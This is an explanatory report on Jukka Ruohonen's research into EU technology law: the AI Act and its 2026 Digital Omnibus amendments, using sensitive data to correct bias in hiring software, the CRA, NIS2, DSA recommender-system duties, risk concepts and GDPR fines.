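# Jukka Ruohonen's research on the EU AI Act, compliance and incident reporting

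## Who Jukka Ruohonen is and which EU laws the research covers

Jukka Ruohonen is a Finnish researcher in software engineering and cyber security at the University of Southern Denmark. Much of his recent work is about what European Union (EU) technology laws require of the people who build and run software. Few of his papers are mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). One short paper from 2024 covers the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and whether developers may use sensitive personal data to correct bias in hiring systems.

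The rest of the legal work concerns cyber security and data protection. It matters for AI because those laws often cover the same products and accidents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare agent, an AI system that acts on its own, exposing patient data through a compromised connection. That failure could require one report under cyber security law and another under data protection law, to different authorities.

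### Career and publications

Ruohonen's doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku in Finland, *Essays on Software Vulnerability Coordination* (2022), collects ten peer-reviewed papers on how people who find security flaws, software makers and intermediaries share, fix and disclose those flaws. Ville Leppänen of Turku and Sami Hyrynsalmi of Lappeenranta University of Technology supervised the work and co-wrote several of the papers. The papers mainly use regression analysis, which estimates how one quantity varies with others. Ruohonen concluded that disclosure had been fairly efficient when it worked, and that the obstacles were more social than technical because the parties had different incentives. Ruohonen's later interest in law fits this conclusion, since reporting duties and fines can change incentives.

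By late 2024 his papers listed his address as the University of Southern Denmark in Sønderborg. An undated author profile, Internet Policy Review's *Jukka Ruohonen*, lists him as an assistant professor. That title may be out of date, since a February 2026 preprint names the same university but gives no rank. A supervision record, University of Southern Denmark's *Data Protection Software Engineering Techniques*, lists him at the Center for Industrial Software in the Maersk Mc-Kinney Moller Institute. It also lists him as a supervisor of Kalle Hjerppe, a Turku doctoral student and his most regular co-author on data protection, for a period ending in April 2026. In Denmark he has written mostly with Qusai Ramadan, Mubashrah Saddiqa and Eun-Young Kang.

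An online bibliography, CSAuthors' *Jukka Ruohonen*, credits him with at least 98 papers between 2015 and 2025. Two of the entries are datasets and one paper appears twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper, which leaves 95. There are 23 entries for 2025 and only one for 2022, the year of the dissertation. The early titles deal with vulnerabilities, malware and the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Data protection law first appears in 2019, and the EU's newer cyber security laws in 2024. The 2025 entries still include studies of the Linux kernel and of packages for the programming language PHP. Going by titles, only three entries are closely related to AI: the hiring paper, a study of how people perceive recommender systems, and a position paper on specifying fairness requirements.

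That list stops in November 2025, so it doesn't include the February 2026 preprint on the EU's new vulnerability database. The University of Southern Denmark's research portal has three conference papers dated 2026, but all three already appear in the bibliography under 2025.

### The five laws

Four of the five laws are regulations, which apply directly and in the same words in every member state. The fifth, NIS2, is a directive, which sets a result that each state must achieve by transposing it into national law. What a company must do under NIS2 therefore depends partly on the country. The deadline for transposition was October 2024, and Ruohonen (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on the NIS2 Directive*, noted that transposition was continuing after that date.

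The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds organisations that handle personal data and protects the people the data describe. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health or religion, unless one of ten exceptions applies. National data protection authorities enforce the law and can impose fines.

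NIS2, adopted in 2022, covers the cyber security of organisations that society depends on. It divides them into essential and important entities, with heavier duties for the essential ones. It lists eleven sectors of high criticality, including energy, transport, banking, healthcare and central government, and a further group that includes postal services, waste management and search engines. National authorities supervise these organisations, and national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) receive their incident reports.

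The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to makers of hardware and software products, whoever their customers are. It grew out of product safety law and is meant to protect buyers and users from poor security. National market surveillance authorities, which can act against unsafe goods, enforce it. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), the duty to report certain security problems began on 11 September 2026, and the remaining requirements, including patching, apply from 11 December 2027.

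The difference between the last two laws affects how easily a firm can assess its risks. Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski (2025) point out in *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* that a firm building software for one known customer can find out in advance whether NIS2 covers that customer. A firm that sells the same product to everyone may struggle even to carry out a risk analysis, because it does not know where the product will run.

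The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries. Its strictest duties fall on the largest platforms and search engines, which must assess the systemic risks they create. The Act protects users from illegal content and wider harms, such as harm to children. The European Commission supervises the largest services, and national coordinators supervise most of the others. In one of its formal investigations, reported by EU Law Live, the Commission is examining whether Snapchat fails to protect children adequately.

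The AI Act applies to providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it sets stricter requirements for systems that pose more risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. High-risk systems, including those used for recruitment, credit assessment and education, must meet extensive requirements on documentation, risk management and control. Some lower-risk systems have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most simple tools, such as spell checkers, face no specific requirements.

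Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, describe enforcement as split between the Union level, with the Commission's AI Office and a European AI Board, and the national level, with market surveillance and other authorities. The AI Office now has sole authority over many systems built on general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, this applies when one provider makes both the model and the system and, since this summer, also when two companies in the same group make them.

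### Which AI Act duties apply now

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed that schedule with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records that it was signed on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, three days after publication. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

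The Digital Omnibus for AI mainly postponed the high-risk requirements. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the stated reason was that companies should have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. The standards were late. In July 2026, the standard on quality management had passed its formal vote, but the one on bias had not yet gone out for public consultation.

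The dates for some duties did not change. General-purpose models have been under their own rules since August 2025, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the general date for most of the remaining duties. Two changes took effect only days ago, on 2 December 2026. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video had until then to meet the transparency rules for such content if their systems were on the market before August, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Two new prohibitions took effect the same day, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes them as relating to the generation of non-consensual intimate material, or sexual deepfakes.

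| Applies from | Duty | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining duties, including transparency for new generative systems | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Transparency for generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions | None |
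| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) in each member state | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which are failures that lead to certain grave harms. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of that duty. If that date is right, the new calendar requires a provider of hiring software to start reporting serious incidents sixteen months before the software has to meet the high-risk requirements.

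Because of the delay, the strict rules that Ruohonen analyses in his hiring paper are still a year away. The Omnibus also extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so part of the law he analysed has changed since he wrote the paper.

### Methods, and which papers have passed peer review

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) is a scenario analysis. Ruohonen imagines engineers who have found a bias in a recruitment system and assesses, for each scenario, whether a given fix would be lawful. In the mapping studies, he and his co-authors compare two texts, such as the CRA and the GDPR, and record which duties correspond.

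The 2025 study of risk is closer to ordinary legal interpretation. Ruohonen and colleagues sort five laws by how each one frames risk, for example whether it treats a risk as the probability of a threat multiplied by its impact. The five include the GDPR, NIS2 and the CRA but not the AI Act or the DSA. The study covers only the statutes, not case law, so a company cannot learn from it how a court or regulator will apply those laws.

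For the NIS2 literature review, Ruohonen searched the databases of six scientific publishers and kept 37 peer-reviewed publications in English that discussed the directive in more than three sentences. He found that many of them listed other EU laws without analysing them. Only five discussed NIS2 together with its sister directive on the resilience of critical entities, although both rely on the same list of organisations. The AI Act is not among the related laws he tabulated. Most of the sample dates from 2024, too early for anyone to have measured whether NIS2 improves security.

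The last method is statistical analysis, which Ruohonen has applied to GDPR fines and to vulnerability records. NIS2 called for a European Union Vulnerability Database, which is maintained by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (Ruohonen, 2026) compares 1,510 flaws in the database that attackers were known to have exploited with 1,291 that ENISA or a national CSIRT had coordinated. The paper dates the data collection to 15 December 2026, which must be a slip, since the preprint appeared in February 2026. The exploited flaws were more severe, with median scores above eight on the usual ten-point scale. They also had a much higher estimated chance of being exploited within the next 30 days, with a median of 73%.

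Ruohonen takes the second result as tentative support for that scoring system. This seems generous, because he collected the scores after the attacks, and only a score from before an attack can show that the system predicts anything. He leaves that test to further research.

Spain's national cyber security institute had coordinated more of the flaws than all the other public authorities together. Poland came second, Finland and Slovakia had handled a few, and the other national authorities had handled none. ENISA's share was about 2.1%, although the new laws give it a coordinating role. None of the flaws coordinated by the authorities was also listed as exploited, and Ruohonen infers that the authorities have not been active in checking whether attackers are using the flaws they handle. The same pattern could also arise if researchers who report flaws through official channels often do so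 before any attacker has found them.

Peer review is uneven across this research, and least common for papers on the newest laws. The hiring paper, the NIS2 review, the 2025 study of risk, the database study and a 2024 paper on vulnerability coordination under the CRA are preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. The study of GDPR fines appeared in the journal *Information Systems* in 2022, the one on recommender systems in *First Monday* in 2024, and one on incident and crisis management in *Computers & Security* in 2025. The University of Southern Denmark lists two mapping studies of the CRA as peer-reviewed workshop papers from 2025. A preprint label can be out of date. For example, CSAuthors still lists a paper on delays in scoring vulnerabilities only as a preprint, although the dissertation gives its journal and volume.

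## Bias correction and recommender systems under EU law

### The dilemma in the hiring paper

Under the AI Act, a company that builds hiring software must check whether the software discriminates. To learn whether it ranks ethnic minority candidates below equally qualified others, the company needs to know which candidates belong to a minority. But ethnic origin is a special category of personal data, and the GDPR generally prohibits its use. In *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, Ruohonen imagines engineers who face this dilemma.

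Ruohonen takes fairness to mean only non-discrimination, and bias to mean that the data do not represent the wider population. This definition of bias suits the legal question, because the obvious remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to collect more personal data. But it leaves out other causes of unfairness. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that the AI Act does not define bias, and that unfairness can also come from an algorithm's design or from real inequalities that the data accurately reflect. For example, if a hospital's managers used to prefer native-born nurses, software trained on a complete record of their decisions would learn the same preference, and more data of the same kind would not help.

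EU law sets a minimum list of protected characteristics in employment, which member states can extend. Ruohonen notes that Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France have added trade union membership, so a company selling the same software across Europe may have to test for different kinds of bias in different countries.

### Argumentative compliance and the six conditions

Ruohonen calls his method argumentative compliance. It comes from software engineering, where developers argue that a design meets a requirement. He uses two of its patterns of reasoning. Under "necessary conditions", he checks whether each measure the engineers take is legally valid, because a single invalid measure makes the plan non-compliant. Under "compensating measures", he considers whether the engineers could have used an alternative, such as artificial data instead of real applicants' data.

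In the literature Ruohonen draws on, the necessary-conditions test checks whether a goal would have failed without the measure. His version checks only legality, so a plan can pass even if it does little to remove the bias.

The alternatives matter because of Article 10(5) of the original AI Act. It let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since moved the conditions to a new Article 4a, and its recitals describe them as the same ones. In the text on EUR-Lex, a provider must meet all six:

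1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures protect the data.
3. The provider controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
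6. The provider's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions come on top of the GDPR, so the engineers also need one of its exceptions.

### One hiring system in eight scenarios

A hypothetical company is building software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs at a group of hospitals. Before release, its engineers find that it ranks some applicants too low. Ruohonen's eight scenarios cover what the company might do next.

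It could ask applicants for consent to use data about their ethnic origin. Ruohonen considers this non-compliant. Someone who wants a job may not feel free to refuse, and EU data protection regulators do not accept consent as freely given when the employer has so much more power. He does not discuss paid volunteers who have not applied for a job. Their consent might be valid, since the hospitals have no power over them.

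If the software disadvantages older women, the company is in an easier position because age and gender are not special categories, so neither the GDPR's ban nor the six conditions apply. Ruohonen finds this scenario compliant and suggests that the company could rely on a legal obligation as its ordinary GDPR ground. That ground is open to doubt, because anti-discrimination laws forbid unequal treatment but do not clearly order a software company to collect data. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) also explains that the EU directives bind private parties only through national law. The AI Act's own duty to examine high-risk systems for bias would be a firmer basis, but it does not apply to hiring software until December 2027.

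The engineers could also find a real bias that EU law does not clearly recognise, for example if the software treats older women badly but older men and younger women fairly. In *Parris*, the EU's Court of Justice found no combined discrimination on two grounds where the claimant could not prove discrimination on each ground separately.

Ruohonen considers ethnic origin the most important case. Here the company collects sensitive data to correct the ranking, and he concludes that it can comply by relying on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. The AI Act's recitals refer to that exception, but it requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate and provides safeguards. Article 10(5) of the AI Act was probably that basis. The Act's original Article 2(7), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), left the GDPR unaffected "without prejudice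 to" Article 10(5), which suggests that lawmakers meant Article 10(5) to have some effect on data protection law.

Even so, the exception only lifts the ban on processing sensitive data. The company still needs one of the GDPR's six ordinary legal grounds for processing data, and Ruohonen names none in this scenario. He assumes that the company meets its other GDPR obligations, so an important part of his argument is incomplete.

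If the company then uses the ethnicity data to advertise training courses to nurses, it plainly breaks both the AI Act's rule that such data may be used only for bias correction and the GDPR's rule against using data for incompatible purposes. It probably breaks the deletion condition too.

Deleting the data is a problem even for a company with no such plans. Ruohonen observes that many developers keep retraining their models after launch. If the nursing software learns from new applications every month, the bias may return after the company has deleted the data it needs to detect it. The company could collect the data again and justify each round separately. A long retention period would not help, because the company must delete the data as soon as it has corrected the bias.

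It is also hard to say when that has happened. As Meding explains, some common measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so a system can pass one and fail another. Developers can pick whichever measure makes their system look fair.

In the data-sharing scenario, the company sends its ethnicity data to specialists overseas. Ruohonen finds this non-compliant because the AI Act's fourth condition forbids it, even though the GDPR may allow it. The specialists could instead send their method to the company, which would run it on its own computers. Read literally, the same condition would also stop the hospitals from giving their applicants' ethnicity data to the company that has the software. The article does not settle whether a cloud host working for the company counts as another party.

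The company might also collect nurses' CVs from public websites and infer ethnicity from the photographs. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public. Ruohonen still thinks non-compliance is likely enough to worry about, because several authorities have fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI, often over lawfulness and transparency. The Greek fine was 20 million euros. Clearview is an imperfect comparison, since it collected faces to identify people. A better objection is that a nurse who posts a photograph has not stated an ethnic origin. The company would be guessing, and wrong guesses would also make its bias test less reliable.

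In the scenario on synthetic and anonymised data, the company uses real applicants' data, and academics later show that census data would have been enough. Ruohonen thinks this could show that the company's use of sensitive data was non-compliant. The sixth condition gives the company some defence, because it must record why it rejected the alternatives. Census data could also show only that few minority nurses apply, not how the software ranks those who do. Nor do synthetic data always avoid the GDPR, as Ruohonen implies. The finished data may not be personal, but they are often produced from real people's records.

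In the last scenario, the company has collected no sensitive data, but its software uses home addresses. If minorities live mostly in certain suburbs, the address is a proxy for ethnicity. Names can also be proxies. Ruohonen gives no firm verdict. The company could collect every protected characteristic, find which other variables correlate with them, adjust or remove those variables and then delete the sensitive data. This would conflict with the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible. As an alternative, he suggests anonymised recruitment, in which applicants leave out details known to cause discrimination. Research has found that this reduces discrimination, particularly in the early stages of hiring.

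Using a proxy is not automatically unlawful. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that required applicants to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded a large majority of women, and the Court of Justice treated it as indirect discrimination, which an employer can sometimes justify with a legitimate aim and proportionate means. A hospital might be able to justify using addresses if on-call nurses had to arrive quickly. Some proxies, such as pregnancy, are so closely tied to a characteristic that using them is direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify.

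This makes anonymised recruitment a weaker solution than Ruohonen suggests. Removing names does not remove addresses, and a hospital without ethnicity data cannot easily tell whether the ranking is fair. If a rejected nurse presents enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination, the hospital has to prove that it did not discriminate.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

Ruohonen wrote partly in response to a 2023 article by Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius on whether the GDPR needs a new exception for using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by AI. By his account, they argued that it might, and he replied that the AI Act had largely dealt with their concern. This overstated the Act's reach in 2024, because Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. It did not cover a hospital using someone else's hiring software, or developers of systems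 outside the high-risk category.

The Omnibus has closed much of that gap. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use sensitive data to correct bias, according to the Council of the EU. Two months later, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, National Law Review reports. The final law replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which covers all these providers and deployers but allows the use only when it is strictly necessary and meets the six conditions.

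None of Ruohonen's conclusions is reversed, and the one on ethnic origin is stronger. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, correcting bias is a substantial public interest and the AI Act provides a legal basis for it. The hospitals can now test the nursing software themselves. Under the recitals, the legal basis should apply from the AI Act's general start date, so the software company can start testing before the high-risk requirements apply.

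The ordinary GDPR ground remains a problem, especially for the hospitals. Article 4a creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, so a hospital could not easily use it to claim a legal obligation and would need another ground. The new exception also covers only AI, so a hospital could not rely on it when using ethnicity data to check whether its human recruiters discriminate.

Meding, who cites Ruohonen's paper as a short study of fairness and the AI Act, expects technical standards to clarify some of the high-risk provisions. The GDPR may also change. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that on 21 October EU governments agreed their negotiating position on a separate data omnibus, which is not yet law and would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

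### What Europeans told the Commission about recommender systems

Recommender systems also rank things automatically, choosing which products, videos or articles a person sees. Ruohonen (2023) studied public opinion about them in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, using responses to the European Commission's consultation on the planned Digital Services Act (DSA). The consultation ran from June to September 2020 and drew 2,863 valid responses. It included two open questions about recommender systems, one on whether people could find out why a platform had recommended something to them and one on what measures were needed.

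Ruohonen first sorted the answers into categories and counted them, then reread them to find common themes. Finally, he compared the themes with EU policy, using a version of grounded theory, a method that builds explanations from data. He machine-translated many of the answers. For each claim, he cites the rows of the public dataset that support it, so others can check his reading.

Most of the opinions were negative. People called recommendations creepy, misleading and strange, and some suspected that their phones were listening to them. Ruohonen counted 583 answers in which people said there was not enough information about recommendations, and 58 in which they said there was at least some. He describes the first view as that of the majority. Those 583 answers are 91% of the 641 he could classify on this point, but only a fifth of all responses.

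Several respondents had requested their data under the GDPR and received nothing useful. Others had refused consent to personalised advertising and still got it. Many respondents blamed poor enforcement of the GDPR.

Disinformation and hate speech were by far the most common concern, with 697 mentions. Illegal or harmful content came next with 41, and bias and discrimination had 31. The first figure should be read with caution, because Ruohonen found many identical answers in English, German and French and suspects an organised campaign, though he adds that hundreds of the answers were unique.

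Many people also thought the recommendations were poor. Staff working on alcohol policy, for example, kept seeing adverts for alcohol. Ruohonen notes that this gives some reason to doubt how much harm the systems do, since a system that misjudges people so badly may not be very good at manipulating them.

Respondents most often asked for transparency, followed by a choice over whether to use recommender systems. Many also wanted outside audits, and a surprising number wanted a complete ban. Businesses worried mainly about trade secrets. Ruohonen points out that their objections did not address the demand for choice.

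Ruohonen acknowledges that people who answer an EU consultation are not typical Europeans. He also did not separate citizens from companies and campaign groups, so the counts cannot show how much these groups disagreed.

### The DSA's response and systemic risk

Ruohonen then compares these demands with the final DSA and finds three sets of duties on recommender systems. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their systems in plain language. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce the risks their systems create. He concludes that the DSA partly met the demands for choice and audits, but that its duties are weak. He argues that a few vague sentences in the terms of service would hardly inform anyone. People can opt out of profiling, but lawmakers did not adopt the stronger proposal to make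 platforms get permission first. He suggests that lobbying may explain the weak result, but presents this only as a hypothesis for others to test.

Ruohonen's criticism goes too far where he writes that the harms and threats people described in the consultation did not explicitly enter the DSA's rules on recommender systems. The DSA requires the largest services to assess four kinds of systemic risk, which Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, list as illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, threats to civic debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. These overlap heavily with the consultation complaints. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) notes that the DSA names the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks. Ruohonen also says that the assessments should cover manipulation and the amplification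 of illegal content.

A fairer criticism is that these duties are vague. The DSA lists systemic risks without defining the term. Hacker and colleagues report that critics fear this leaves its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. The vagueness also affects outside researchers, who can request platform data under the DSA only for work that helps identify systemic risks or assess the measures against them. *The Great Data Standoff* warns that such a broad concept can make these requests difficult.

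Ruohonen does not take up that debate in this study, and no other title in *Jukka Ruohonen*, his bibliography up to November 2025, concerns systemic risk under the DSA. Hacker and colleagues connect the subject to hiring, arguing that both the DSA and the AI Act overlook the large-scale discrimination that could result if many employers relied on the same biased language model. The DSA's risk duties would not normally cover such a model, because they apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

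## Turning EU law into software requirements, and how the GDPR was enforced

In the hiring paper, Ruohonen judged whether an engineering plan was lawful. His mapping studies deal with an earlier stage, when engineers turn a statute into a list of software requirements. Functional requirements describe what the software does, such as installing an update, while non-functional requirements describe qualities it must have, such as confidentiality. Both the GDPR and the CRA require confidentiality, but apart from mentioning encryption they leave engineers to work out how to achieve it.

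### What the CRA adds for a product that already meets the GDPR

In *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang (2025) imagined a product that handles personal data and already complies with the GDPR, and asked what its maker would still have to do under the CRA. They took the CRA's essential requirements from the annex that lists them, and the GDPR's requirements from earlier research on it. They treated requirements found in both laws as overlaps and those found only in the CRA as new work.

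They extracted the CRA's requirements by reading, without a formal method, because they considered them easy to identify, though not always easy to interpret. They sorted the requirements into twelve groups, five of which overlap with the GDPR. The number twelve has no legal meaning, since other readers could divide the annex differently.

| Requirement group | Also in the GDPR? | What the CRA requires |
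|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Yes | Protect data, commands, programs and settings, and limit harm to other networks |
| Data minimisation | Yes | Use only necessary data, personal or not |
| Traceability | Yes | Record and monitor relevant activity inside the product |
| Data erasure | Yes | Let users remove all data and settings easily and permanently |
| Security testing | Yes | Test and review security regularly |
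| No known vulnerabilities | No | Ship without known exploitable flaws |
| Secure defaults | No | Ship with secure settings, with an exception for some tailor-made business products |
| Security updates | No | Provide free patches, normally for at least five years |
| Smaller attack surface | No | Limit the points where an attacker could get in |
| Exploitation mitigation | No | Build in techniques that make flaws harder to exploit or less damaging |
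| Software bill of materials | No | Keep a list of the product's software components |
| Vulnerability coordination | No | Fix flaws without delay and follow a disclosure policy |

Even where the CRA overlaps with the GDPR, as it does on traceability, it can mean new work. Suppose a company sells a video doorbell and already logs events relevant to the GDPR, such as an owner deleting a recording. The CRA also covers access to data, services and functions. Ruohonen and colleagues take this to mean that the product should, in principle, log every time someone creates, reads, changes or deletes data, and perhaps every time the device joins a network. The engineers would therefore have to add a record of who viewed each recording and who changed the settings.

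That log would reveal when people were at home, and both laws require the company to keep data to a minimum. Ruohonen and colleagues expect that firms will have to balance logging against data minimization, partly because logging everything becomes impractical at scale. The CRA requires logging only of "relevant" activity, so the engineers can leave some things out.

Some of the seven requirements listed as new in the table overlap with the GDPR. The GDPR already requires data protection by default, so a doorbell that streamed to the public internet by default would probably break both laws. It also requires security that takes account of the state of the art. In a separate study of risk, Ruohonen and colleagues interpret this as ruling out outdated or insecure measures. A company that knowingly left a serious vulnerability unpatched could therefore already be breaching the GDPR.

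The imagined starting point does not suit every company either. If the doorbell stores recordings only in the owner's home and the maker never handles them, the maker may have few GDPR duties over those recordings and much more to do under the CRA.

The CRA's text on EUR-Lex sets a minimum support period of five years, unless the maker expects people to use the product for less time, in which case support must last for that shorter period. Ruohonen and colleagues call this wording vague in the mapping study, but it is clearer than they suggest. Each security update must also stay available for at least ten years after its release.

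### How the requirements compare with known countermeasures

In *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations*, Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025) tested whether the legal requirements relate to real attacks. They compared the twelve groups of requirements with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and countermeasures maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. Ruohonen matched each countermeasure to the most fitting requirement, and his two co-authors reviewed the matches and disagreed on only four.

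Of ATT&CK's 44 countermeasures for enterprises, 41 matched a requirement. The three without a match were training users, running a threat intelligence platform, and setting up a separate communication channel for use during an incident. These are tasks for an organisation more than features of a product. ATT&CK had nothing that directly matched the requirements for data minimisation, data erasure or vulnerability coordination.

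The paper concludes that the two align well and that this adds to the CRA's legitimacy. But the matching rule made a good result likely. A countermeasure that fitted no specific requirement could be assigned to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and almost any security measure protects at least one of those. The study also did not test a product, so it cannot show that meeting the CRA's requirements would stop an attack.

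### What risk means in five laws

Manufacturers have to apply the CRA's requirements on the basis of a risk analysis. A firm covered by several laws may have to do more than one such analysis, and the laws do not all address the same harms. The 2025 study of risk by Ruohonen and colleagues covers the GDPR, the CRA and NIS2, as well as the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which provides for security certification schemes, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), which protects essential services from a wide range of dangers.

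| Law | What it mainly protects | Kinds of security covered | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act | Products and their users | Technical | Development |
| GDPR | The people whom the data describe | Technical, organisational | Development and operation |
| CRA | Products and their users | Technical, organisational | Development and operation |
| NIS2 | Critical infrastructure | Technical, organisational, human | Development and operation |
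| CER | Critical infrastructure | Organisational, human, national | Operation |

By their reading, all five laws treat risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much damage it would do, but the CRA refers to the size of a loss or disruption, and the GDPR to people's rights and freedoms. A doorbell that leaks one family's recordings may cause little disruption but seriously harm the family. Risk under the Cybersecurity Act also depends on the attacker's skills and resources. Products certified at its "substantial" level should withstand attackers with limited skills and resources, while those at the "high" level must pass testing by skilled attackers.

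Ruohonen and colleagues classify CER as the only one of the five that covers natural disasters as well as man-made risks. This is doubtful because NIS2 also requires an "all-hazards approach" and mentions fire and flood in its recitals. A hospital that followed their classification might leave a flooded server room out of its NIS2 analysis.

They also find that none of the five laws explicitly deals with acceptable risk or with residual risk, the risk left after a firm has taken precautions. Firms must instead interpret words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate". The AI Act is more explicit, since its Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge the remaining risk to be acceptable.

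For a firm that falls under several laws, the authors recommend doing one risk analysis for the overlapping parts of the CRA, CER and NIS2 and handling the remaining duties case by case. They also suggest considering the GDPR's security requirements together with the CRA's. This seems sensible if the firm assesses harm to people separately from harm to its business or service. But the authors did not test the approach in a company, so the study doesn't show how much work it would save.

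The mapping study also leaves out costs, though it concludes that the CRA's requirements do not seem "overly burdensome". The study of risk concludes that the compliance burden has increased. Both could be true, but neither study measures working hours, fees or delays, or compares small firms with large ones. The mapping study itself cites industry surveys in which firms rarely carried out security audits and only occasionally analysed their attack surface, so those firms could have a lot of work to do to comply.

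### How CRA compliance counts towards the AI Act

The study of risk deliberately leaves out the CRA's link to the AI Act, which is important for AI developers. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 12 of the CRA, as published on EUR-Lex, a high-risk AI system that is also a CRA product counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 on three conditions:

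1. The product meets the CRA's essential requirements for products.
2. The maker's processes meet the essential requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
3. The maker's CRA declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the CRA gives a technical meaning to a term that the AI Act left open. This does not extend to accuracy and robustness, which the provider must still prove under the AI Act.

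The third condition means ordinary product security may not be enough. None of the twelve groups in Ruohonen's mapping is specific to AI, but Article 15 also covers attacks such as poisoning a system's training data. A technical standard on AI cyber security should eventually help providers show they have dealt with such attacks. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, it was still a working draft in early 2026.

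The CRA also lets the maker of such a system include its cyber security analysis in the risk assessment that another EU law requires, which gives some legal support to the single analysis that Ruohonen and colleagues recommend. Proving compliance may still take two procedures. The AI Act's procedure normally applies, but it sometimes lets providers check their own compliance. In those cases, the cyber security part must go through the CRA's own procedure for some products that the CRA classes as important or critical.

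Hiring software might not benefit from Article 12 of the CRA. Ruohonen and colleagues list software as a service among the CRA's exclusions, so a system that hospitals use only through a web browser would probably have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act directly. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 also starts to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk requirements for standalone systems.

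### What the early GDPR fines showed

What a firm risks by ignoring such requirements depends on enforcement, and the GDPR has the longest record of fines among the laws covered here. In *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines*, Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020) analysed 154 cases from a tracker run by the law firm CMS, using data collected in February 2020. They kept cases with an official decision document, about 72% of those in the tracker, and machine-translated the documents into English. Most fines were between about 400 and 163,000 euros, but a few were in the millions.

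The decisions contained 252 references to GDPR articles. Two articles clearly dominated: Article 5, on general principles such as data minimisation, and Article 6, on the legal grounds for using data. Their exact combined share is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Ruohonen and Hjerppe put it at 87% of all references, which would leave about 33 for the rest of the GDPR. But they also report at least seven references to each of four other articles, and Article 32, on security, was cited more often than most. Those five articles alone would account for at least 35.

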